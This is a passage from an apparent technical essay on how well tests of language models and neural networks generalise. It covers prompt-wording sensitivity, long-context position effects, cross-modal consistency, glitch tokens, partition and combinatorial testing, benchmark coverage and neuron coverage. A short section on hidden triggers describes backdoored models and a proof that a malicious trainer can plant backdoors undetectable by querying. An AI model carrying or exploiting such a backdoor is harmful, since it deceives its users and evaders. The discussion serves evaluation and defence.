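In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing, capital letters and the characters that separate its parts. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

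Some of that sensitivity comes from the grading method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. With conventional automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The conventional scoring was rigid and had marked correct answers wrong because of their wording or layout.

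Hua and colleagues conclude that models are much steadier across prompt templates than people had thought, and their evidence is strong for average accuracy. But a tester who wants one prompt to stand in for similar ones needs individual answers to stay the same, and the study's results on that are weaker. Human graders checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question asked in all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

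Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers because they partly cancel. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) calls it a flip when a model answers a question correctly but gets an equivalent version wrong. Tran's *perturber* (2026) describes an IBM tool that makes small edits to prompts. In its tests, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost unchanged.

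Larger models still react to mistakes that real users make. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and checked that the edits kept the information needed to answer. For each type of edit they took the most harmful version on each benchmark and averaged the resulting drops in accuracy:

| Type of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
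|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, missing small words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra characters at the start or end | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added persona, emotion or explanation | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Both models date from 2025, and the drops are larger than a typical user would cause because they reflect the worst edit. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning, though asking Claude to reason step by step only reduced its average drop under the most harmful word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit alone.

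Rewording a prompt does not always change how a model responds. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models to weigh harms to living things against damage to objects, for instance when rain falls on an unframed watercolour and on a spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living thing first. This result is an average, so individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

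*Framing Matters* (2026) uses plain paraphrases as a baseline to separate the effect of a slanted account from ordinary instability. Value-laden narration flipped decisions about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrase did, while vivid narration made no difference. A slanted account may not count as similar to the neutral one, since a person might reasonably respond to the slant too.

In the Lipschitz argument, if a model passes a test by a wide margin, it also passes on nearby inputs. The obvious candidate for measuring that margin is the model's confidence. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found only a weak link between confidence and stability under rewording in medical questions. Several models stayed highly confident even when their predictions changed with the wording, and models specialised in medicine were not consistently more stable.

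### Position and filler in long contexts

Moving a question within a long prompt can change whether a model answers it correctly, even though the question's wording stays the same. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) embedded school maths problems in up to 64,000 tokens of other material. When that material consisted of solved maths problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash correctly answered 96% of the questions placed at the end of the prompt and 8% of those placed in the middle.

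Newer models did better, but how much better depended on the filler. At the longest length, three of the four newer models stayed within six points of their end-of-prompt accuracy, and the fourth lost 32. But when the filler was unanswered maths questions, all four lost 16 to 56 points. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. Each condition used only 50 problems, so the exact figures are rough, but the largest gaps are still clear.

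Researchers disagree about whether longer input by itself worsens a model's performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank space as filler, or masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

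Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking leaves a gap that never occurs in training. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. A small Qwen model answered correctly at least 96% of the time when 32,000 tokens of neutral filler were visible, but about 50% of the time when the same filler was masked.

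When Liu instead filled the prompt with sentences of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the prompt marked which code was correct, so a careful person would also have had to guess, and part of the drop reflects this ambiguity. In shorter prompts without such a conflict, accuracy stayed at 97% or more.

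Both studies can be right, since Liu's main task is looking up information and MMLU requires reasoning. Even in Liu's own tests, blank space lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score from 59% to 36% at about 4,000 tokens. If a model passes a test with bland filler, that is weak evidence that it would pass at the same length with realistic documents.

Testers can't save effort by testing only the worst position, because it varies. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, finds that accuracy is lowest in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but that most models are most accurate there when filling in a missing sentence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the pattern also varied with the model and the context length.

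### The same content as text, image or speech

A user can type a question, photograph it or read it aloud. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions that the model could transcribe correctly from the picture, so misread letters do not explain the differences. The share of questions that received the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for the least consistent model to 90.7% for the most consistent, GPT-5-mini. Text colour and resolution also affected the answers, but the font did not.

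*XModBench* (2025) found audio harder for models than images or text. In *VākQA* (2026), switching from typed to spoken questions in Telugu made Gemini's answers worse on 21% of questions, better on 13% and no different on 66%. When asked aloud for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival. Translating the typed questions into English affected about as many answers as asking them aloud did.

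Comparisons between voice and text systems need care because the systems can differ in more than their input. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while the best voice system completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with accents and background noise. But GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length before answering, completed only 54%. Most of the gap in clean audio may therefore come from the voice system's lack of such reasoning.

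*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found one set of reasoning questions on which Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with speech, partly because of how the model formatted its answers.

Spoken wording affects accuracy even when the prompt is text. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) rewrote typed prompts in a casual spoken style. Adding hesitations to the typed version lowered accuracy, but deleting them from the spoken-style version did not restore it, so a developer cannot make the two equivalent just by removing the "ums".

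A distance measured inside the model might track its behaviour better than any distance between the inputs. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, compared the internal activity of three models given the same item as sound and as a picture. In the part of the activity that encodes the answer, the two versions were typically 1.9 to 5.3 times further apart when the model gave different answers than when it gave the same answer. However, a tester can only measure that distance by running the model on both inputs, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

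### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Developers often build a model's vocabulary from a smaller collection of text, separate from the training data. A string common in that collection can get its own token but rarely appear in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how using these under-trained tokens can lead to problems such as made-up facts and garbled output, and gives automatic methods for finding them. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 of these tokens from seven well-known models and three commercial ones.

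Adding one odd username to a prompt barely changes how it looks to a reader, but if the username is an under-trained token, the model can handle the two prompts differently. Similarity in appearance or meaning is therefore not enough to let one prompt stand in for the other. Under-trained tokens are easy to search for, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is small enough to test each one separately. Developers may not need to retrain the model to fix them, since *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens.

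### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a pattern in the input that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave. If someone planted the trigger deliberately, the model has a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one of the roughly 10^25 possible sequences of five tokens. A tester who does not know which one has practically no chance of finding it by adding random sequences to a prompt. But anyone who knows it can add it to a prompt that passed every test and make the model fail, so every passing prompt has a failing neighbour five tokens away.

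In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can turn any machine-learning model into a backdoored version that nobody with a feasible amount of computing can distinguish from the original by querying it. The holder of a secret key can change the output for any input by altering that input slightly. The proof relies on digital signatures, the cryptographic method for confirming who sent a message, and assumes that forging them is infeasible. They also proved that, for one restricted family of training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who inspects the finished model and its training data.

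The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, but not that any model in use has one or that every backdoor is undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) disputes, as its title indicates, that backdoors planted through corrupted training examples are protected from detection in the same way. But more tests cannot rule out the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues describe, so a buyer who does not trust the supplier would need evidence about how the supplier trained the model.

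## Covering categories of inputs and their combinations

Equivalence partitioning is a way to choose tests without measuring how close two inputs are. The tester divides the input space into classes, tests one or a few members of each class, and assumes the other members behave the same way. For the leap-year program, the tester can use the calendar rule to define four classes: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, century years not divisible by 400, and years divisible by 400. The years 2023, 2024, 2100 and 2000 cover all four, and the test of 2100 exposes the fault.

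Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. If every class is homogeneous, one passing test from each shows the program is correct. But to be sure a class is homogeneous, the tester has to know what the program does with every member, and could then prove the program right or wrong without testing it. The four calendar classes are homogeneous for the faulty program, but a typing error that affected only 2036 would make the class containing 2024 and 2036 mixed.

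### Partitions compared with random tests

If a share θ of all inputs fails, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If the tester instead takes one input at random from each of k classes with failure rates θ₁ to θₖ, the probability is 1 − (1 − θ₁) × … × (1 − θₖ). For the faulty leap-year program, θ is 0.75%. How much a partition helps depends on how the tester divides the years:

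| Classes | Tests | Chance of finding the fault, one test per class | Chance with as many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four calendar classes | 4 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Last digit of the year | 10 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Number of digits in the year | 4 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Grouping years by their number of digits is half as effective as picking years at random, even though the grouping seems sensible. Two of its four tests go to years 1 to 99, where the program makes no mistakes.

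Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed that partition testing does well if some class has a high concentration of failures, and can do many times worse than random testing if the failures lie in classes that get too few tests. They also proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. The last-digit classes almost meet this condition, and the gain is tiny. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe a more general rule that partition testing does at least as well as random testing, wherever the failures are, if the number of tests in each class is proportional to the size of the class.

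In simulations, Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, how homogeneous they were and how many of them contained failures. Using a model from earlier researchers, they found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Making the classes more homogeneous helped only slightly. Partition testing gained a clear advantage when it concentrated tests where failures were likely, so Hamlet and Taylor recommend "suspicion testing", which means concentrating tests on the parts of a program that have failed before or that worry their programmers. Gutjahr (1999) later showed that such comparisons had favoured random testing by treating failure rates as known in advance. Partition testing compares better when the rates are uncertain, as they usually are.

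Even when every test passes, partition testing supports only a weak bound on the overall failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one passing test from each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25, which is roughly the same bound that 100 passing random tests would give.

Partitions are more useful for claims about a single category. If one question in 1,000 concerns drug doses, a random sample of 1,000 questions will contain about one of them. A tester who makes dosage questions a separate class can ask 500 of them and estimate the failure rate where a mistake could do the most harm. One question would not be enough, because rewording a question can change a language model's answer, so the model is unlikely to get every question in the class right or every one wrong.

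### Testing combinations of categories

Inputs usually belong to several categories at once. A request to a model has a language, a task, a length and perhaps an attached file, and a fault may appear only when certain values of these factors occur together. Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, requires the test suite to include every combination of values for every set of t factors. Such a suite is called a covering array.

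Suppose a request can be in English or Telugu, short or long, and accompanied by a photograph or a PDF. There are eight possible requests, but four tests contain every pair of values:

- English, short, photograph
- English, long, PDF
- Telugu, short, PDF
- Telugu, long, photograph

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. With 20 factors and five values each, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. But there are only 4,750 pairs of values to cover, because there are 190 ways to choose two factors and 25 pairs of values for each choice. Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 of them.

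| Factors taken together (t) | Combinations to cover | Combinations in each test | Lower limit on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 190 | 25 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,140 | 125 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 4,845 | 625 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 38,760 | 15,625 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 1 | 95 trillion |

Real test suites are larger than the lower limit because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), suggest allowing two to three times as many tests. By that rule, about 75 tests would cover all the pairs and 375 all the triples.

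If a t-way suite passes, none of the 95 trillion combinations can fail, provided that each failure is triggered by particular values of at most t factors and that every input with those values fails. A few hundred tests would then support a worst-case claim, but only under both assumptions.

### How many factors ordinary faults involve

Most of the evidence on the size of t comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn and colleagues compared failures across several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse, and testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109. The most complex flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than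 six.

Testing pairs of factors is not always enough. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairwise tests found over 80% of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives a maximum of six factors per failure across thousands of failure reports. An early NIST summary of six studies called the data "certainly not conclusive".

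Failure reports may also understate how many conditions a fault can require, because people rarely run into a fault that needs ten at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this objection by reporting that, in multiple studies, suites covering four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is strong evidence for programs small enough to test exhaustively, but language models are too large for that.

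### Whether the pattern carries over to language models

In ordinary code, a faulty line often runs only when a few conditions hold. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. A neural network has no separate line for each case, and any part of the input may affect the output, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few factors. Combinatorial testing assumes that they do, according to *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems.

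In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested how image-and-text models respond to combined changes in image and text. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and altered the photographs in five ways, such as blur and heavy compression, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors and odd spacing. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change. They tested all of these on four small open models, including two from the Qwen family.

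Two Qwen models each answered some questions correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. They got 29% and 26% of those questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. In one case, a slight blur and a few misread characters each left the answer "Black" unchanged, but together they changed it to "Brown". The models answered wrongly in fewer than 0.6% of all the tests of combinations, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

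Part of the gap arises because each question had ten times as many chances to fail in the combined tests as in the single ones. But the failures were not just random. About 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran those tests, and roughly five times as many questions failed repeatedly as expected if failures were spread evenly.

They also tried pairwise suites of 25 tests, with four factors: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. If two of these values had been enough to trigger every failure, the suites would have found every affected question. They found much less than that:

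| How the tester chooses 25 combined tests | Share of affected Qwen questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise suites, on average | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Changes that had most often broken other models | about 80% |

Pairwise coverage did better than chance, but knowing where other models had failed was much more useful, as Hamlet and Taylor's work would suggest. The result is consistent with NIST's limit of six factors, because a four-way suite would contain all 400 combinations and so find every failure in the set. But whether a combination caused a failure also depended on the photograph and question, so testing it on one question does not show whether it will cause failures on others. Blur combined with neighbouring-key typing errors was the most damaging pair of changes for both Qwen models, yet it broke only 4.0% and 2.4% of the answers that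 had survived each change separately.

Some failures may depend on how many factors are present rather than which ones. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on designing prompt experiments, cites evidence that models get worse at following all their instructions as the number of instructions grows. A pairwise suite must include every pair of instructions at least once, but it need not include a prompt with all 15 instructions, so a model could pass the suite and still fail to follow one when it receives them all.

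Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to factors with few possible values and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events. Conversations are sequences, and each token position, treated as a factor, would have about 100,000 values. Covering all pairs of tokens would take at least 10^10 tests, or more than a year at 250 requests a second.

Testers can limit the number of combinations by using broad values such as "French" or "long document", but each value then covers a huge class of inputs that is probably not homogeneous. A passing suite then shows only that the model handled at least one example of each combination, which doesn't establish how it performs in the worst case.

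### Benchmarks as lists of categories

Designers of model benchmarks also divide inputs into categories, though they rarely test every combination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark organised around scenarios. A scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. The paper reports results for 98 of the 112 possible pairings of 16 core scenarios with seven types of measure, including accuracy, fairness and robustness.

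HELM made models much easier to compare. Before it, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0% for 30 models. That percentage covers only their own list of 16 scenarios, all in English at the time, so a model could score well on all of them and still fail in Telugu. They acknowledged that nobody can consider every scenario and published a list of what was missing.

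*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. It compares them to a museum in a children's book that supposedly shows everything in the world. The museum's rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

Their main objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks, became standard measures of progress in vision and language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers often assembled such collections from whatever data was easy to obtain, without a theory of what general ability in vision or language consists of. Unless that ability is defined, nobody can say what share of it the tests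 cover. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks with a narrow, practical purpose are useful.

A category's label can also mislead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticisms, describes research showing that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general capabilities, so a developer could present an increase in capability as an improvement in safety. Other categories may be missing. None of the 76 benchmarks that Hudson and colleagues examined in 2024 was dedicated to privacy or security.

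### How much real work benchmarks cover

Researchers can check what benchmarks cover against a list of occupations, which the benchmark designers did not write themselves. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used the US government's O*NET database to classify tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. A language model classified a sample of the tasks, and human checkers agreed with it about 90% of the time.

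Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, which match 13 of 23 broad job families and 35 of 41 skills. At that level of detail, one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered, however many occupations the family contains.

The number of tasks per category is much less even. Most tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the classified examples and law 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. A benchmark average is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles legal work. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and check.

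The choice of categories can change measured coverage considerably. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from skills that many occupations share and reports that its tasks cover between 70.1% and 95.2% of total employment, depending on the skill. A data analysis task can count towards many occupations under this method, even if accountants and biologists analyse very different data. Neither percentage bounds the failure rate, because a covered category may contain any number of failures.

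*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure how varied a set of prompts is. Testers could list task types, writing styles and difficulty levels, then check that the prompts include each one. Or they could convert prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, group similar ones automatically and test every group. Automatic grouping might reveal categories that nobody thought to list, but only among the prompts that testers have collected.

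### Covering the requirements in a prompt

When a language model writes a program, the prompt often states what the program must do. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) uses those requirements as the items that tests should cover. Its criterion identifies requirements that the tests have missed, even if the tests have run every line of the program.

One of their examples asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary. If n is greater than m, the function must return −1. If the model's program omits this check, tests with the ranges 1 to 5 and 7 to 13 still run every line and pass. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 exposes the omission, but a tester who looked only at line coverage would consider that test redundant. The missing century rule in the leap-year program is the same kind of fault.

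To decide which requirements a test covers, Tambon and colleagues use a second language model. They first split the prompt into separate requirements. The model then reads the prompt and a test, and they measure its surprise, which is high if it considers the test inconsistent with the prompt. Next, they adjust the model's attention so that it gives more weight to one requirement, and measure the surprise again. The test covers that requirement if

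surprise with extra attention − original surprise < τ

where τ is a threshold at or just below zero. They set it using a small number of examples, because changing the model's attention also causes small random shifts. The prompt coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

To see whether the criterion helps find faults, the study collected faulty programs that had passed an initial set of tests. The programs came from 88 tasks in HumanEval+ and 68 in LiveCodeBench, two collections of Python problems. A language model then wrote more tests, guided by either the requirements not yet covered or the lines of code not yet run.

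| | Faults detected, guided by code | Faults detected, guided by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 23.5% | 57.4% |

Some of this difference may come from the expected answers in the tests. On HumanEval+, tests guided by code made 61.4% of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but detected only 18.2% of the faults. In the other cases where behavior differed, the tests lacked an expected answer that distinguished the correct program from the faulty one. The model was given the faulty program when it wrote these tests, which may have led it to write wrong expected answers. Tests guided by the prompt also made more of the faulty programs behave differently, 92.0% on HumanEval+, so better expected answers do not explain their whole advantage. Tests guided by code still found nine faults across both collections that tests guided by the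 prompt missed.

Tambon and colleagues tested short programs written from prompts that list their requirements. The method measures how well tests cover one program's requirements, not how well they cover the inputs the model accepts. Users of a general-purpose model can ask for almost anything, and nobody has a complete list of what the model must do in response. A developer might use the same idea to check that tests exercise each written rule for a customer-service model, such as "never promise a refund". One test would cover that rule, but a customer could ask for a refund in countless other ways.

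## Covering the code and the internal activity of a model

Testers without a complete list of requirements can still list the parts of a program and measure what share of them a test suite has used. Software can compute that share without anyone deciding which requests matter. For ordinary programs, the parts are usually lines of code and the decisions in them. For neural networks, researchers have tried counting neurons and, more recently, concepts the network represents.

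### Statements, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that a test suite runs at least once. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's yes-or-no decisions that the suite produces. Suppose the faulty leap-year program starts with the answer "no" and changes it to "yes" if the year is divisible by 4. Testing 2024 alone runs every statement, but full branch coverage also requires a year such as 2023, for which the program leaves the answer as "no".

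Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a stricter criterion for decisions that combine several conditions. For each condition, the suite must include two tests in which that condition changes, the others stay the same and the decision changes too. A correct leap-year program combines three conditions, and four years are enough:

| Year | Divisible by 4 | Not divisible by 100 | Divisible by 400 | Leap year |
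|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the answer changes every time. With ten independent conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

DO-178C, the main guidance on software for aircraft, requires more coverage as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. It requires statement coverage if a failure would be major, adds branch coverage if it would be hazardous, and adds MC/DC if it could be catastrophic. Engineers must derive the tests from the software's requirements, then measure coverage to find code the tests missed. Missed code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

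Even full MC/DC coverage does not show that a program is correct. Suppose a programmer remembers the century rule but types 40 instead of 400. The four years in the table still achieve full MC/DC coverage and pass, but the program is wrong about 25 years, including 2200.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested whether coverage indicates how many faults a test suite is likely to find. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many small, deliberately planted faults each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with detection, and stricter coverage criteria predicted detection no better than simple ones. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, so comparisons that ignore suite size make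 coverage look more informative than it is.

### Why one prompt runs almost all of a model's code

A leap-year program could also store the answers for 9,999 years in a list and return the one for the requested year. Any test would run its single line of code. All the information about leap years would be in the list, and code coverage would not show which entries a tester had checked.

A language model's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, layer after layer, and runs the same instructions whether the prompt is about tax law or a birthday poem. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers the code multiplies by, and these hold what the model has learned. Some models send each token through only a few of many groups of weights, but usually the same code processes every group. A prompt may leave a few branches of the code unused, such as the one that reads images, but testing those branches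 reveals little about the model's answers.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage for 15 neural networks built for tasks such as recognising images, steering a car and detecting malicious software. For most of the networks, a single randomly chosen input ran every line of the Python code, and ten inputs were enough for all 15.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines numbers from the previous layer into one output. If N is the set of neurons, T is the test suite and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, neuron coverage is

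NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares this criterion to statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria that also depend on how strongly each neuron responds. Several of these criteria use each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that fixed cut-offs describe a neuron's behaviour too crudely, and proposes measuring how the outputs in each layer vary together.

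| Criterion | Formula (N is now the number of neurons) | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | s / (k × N) | s: sections that at least one output falls into, after dividing each neuron's training range into k equal sections |
| Boundary | (u + l) / (2 × N) | u: neurons that exceed their training maximum; l: neurons that fall below their training minimum |
| Strong activation | u / N | u, as above |
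| Top-k | r / N | r: neurons that rank among the k highest in their layer on at least one test |
| Layer covariance | Sum of abs(cov(i, j)) over all pairs in each layer, added across layers | cov(i, j): how strongly the outputs of neurons i and j vary together over the suite |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and three tests produce outputs of 3.2, 3.9 and 12. With k = 10, the first two outputs fall into the same section, so the tests cover one of the neuron's ten sections. The third test covers its upper boundary. Layer covariance does not measure the share of a fixed list of items that the tests cover, so there is no natural point at which a suite is complete.

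In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Their criterion closest to MC/DC requires two inputs that differ in their effect on the network in a specific way: one neuron in a layer switches on or off, no other neuron in that layer switches, and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches too. On ten small networks that read handwritten digits, their test suites covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs. Between 6% and 19% of the input pairs revealed a failure, meaning that a small change to a picture changed the network's answer.

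The number of neuron pairs grows quickly with layer size, however. Two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons each have nearly 17 million pairs between them. For a large image network, Sun and colleagues tested only 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups.

### How much the threshold matters

Published figures for neuron coverage can seem to contradict each other. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits through three small networks and covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. But *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that Sun and colleagues covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons with 25 randomly chosen MNIST images.

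Sun and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its output was above zero. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 for this experiment, after rescaling outputs where necessary so that the lowest in a layer became 0 and the highest 1. To count as active, a neuron's output then had to be in the top quarter of its layer's range on at least one image.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how many images it takes to cover a neuron. If a is the fraction of images on which a neuron exceeds the threshold, the chance that n random images cover it is 1 − (1 − a)^n. A neuron that exceeds the threshold on a fifth of all images has a 99.6% chance of being covered by 25 of them. One that exceeds a stricter threshold on one image in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of being covered by 10,000 images.

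Measurements on language models show the same effect. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, changed only the threshold while testing three models on 5,000 texts per task:

| Model | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 37.1% |
| BERT | 100.0% | 99.9% | 83.0% |
| T5 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 70.1% |

The threshold therefore probably explains most of the gap on MNIST. The networks and the choice of which neurons to count may also have differed. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues left out one type of layer because some of its neurons were very hard to activate.

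*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reports that two inputs covered every neuron in LeNet-1, the smallest of the three digit networks, at a threshold of zero. It also reports that ten random inputs cover an average of 30.5% of neurons across the three networks at the same threshold. That figure probably does not describe a threshold of zero, because it is exactly the average of the figures that Pei and colleagues measured at 0.75.

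A neuron coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold, the rescaling and the list of neurons counted. A regulator who required 90% coverage without specifying them would let developers meet the target by lowering the threshold.

### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Pei and colleagues found some evidence that neuron coverage increases with the variety of test inputs. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit had an average of 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. A test suite with many different digits will therefore usually cover more neurons than a suite of the same size with only one.

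They also built a tool that alters images until similar networks disagree about them, which usually means at least one network is wrong. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered towards a guardrail after the tool slightly darkened the road scene. The tool can also try to activate unused neurons as it searches. In three comparisons using images of digits, adding this goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point, but the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements.

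Pei and colleagues defend this trade-off, arguing that many of the disagreements found without the coverage goal could be repeats of a single fault. The altered images differed more from their originals when the tool was set to increase coverage. But this measure of diversity sums pixel changes, and a larger change to an image does not necessarily expose a different fault.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues) points out that researchers had implicitly assumed that raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) returns to the question after an earlier group found a coverage-driven method less effective than a rival method.

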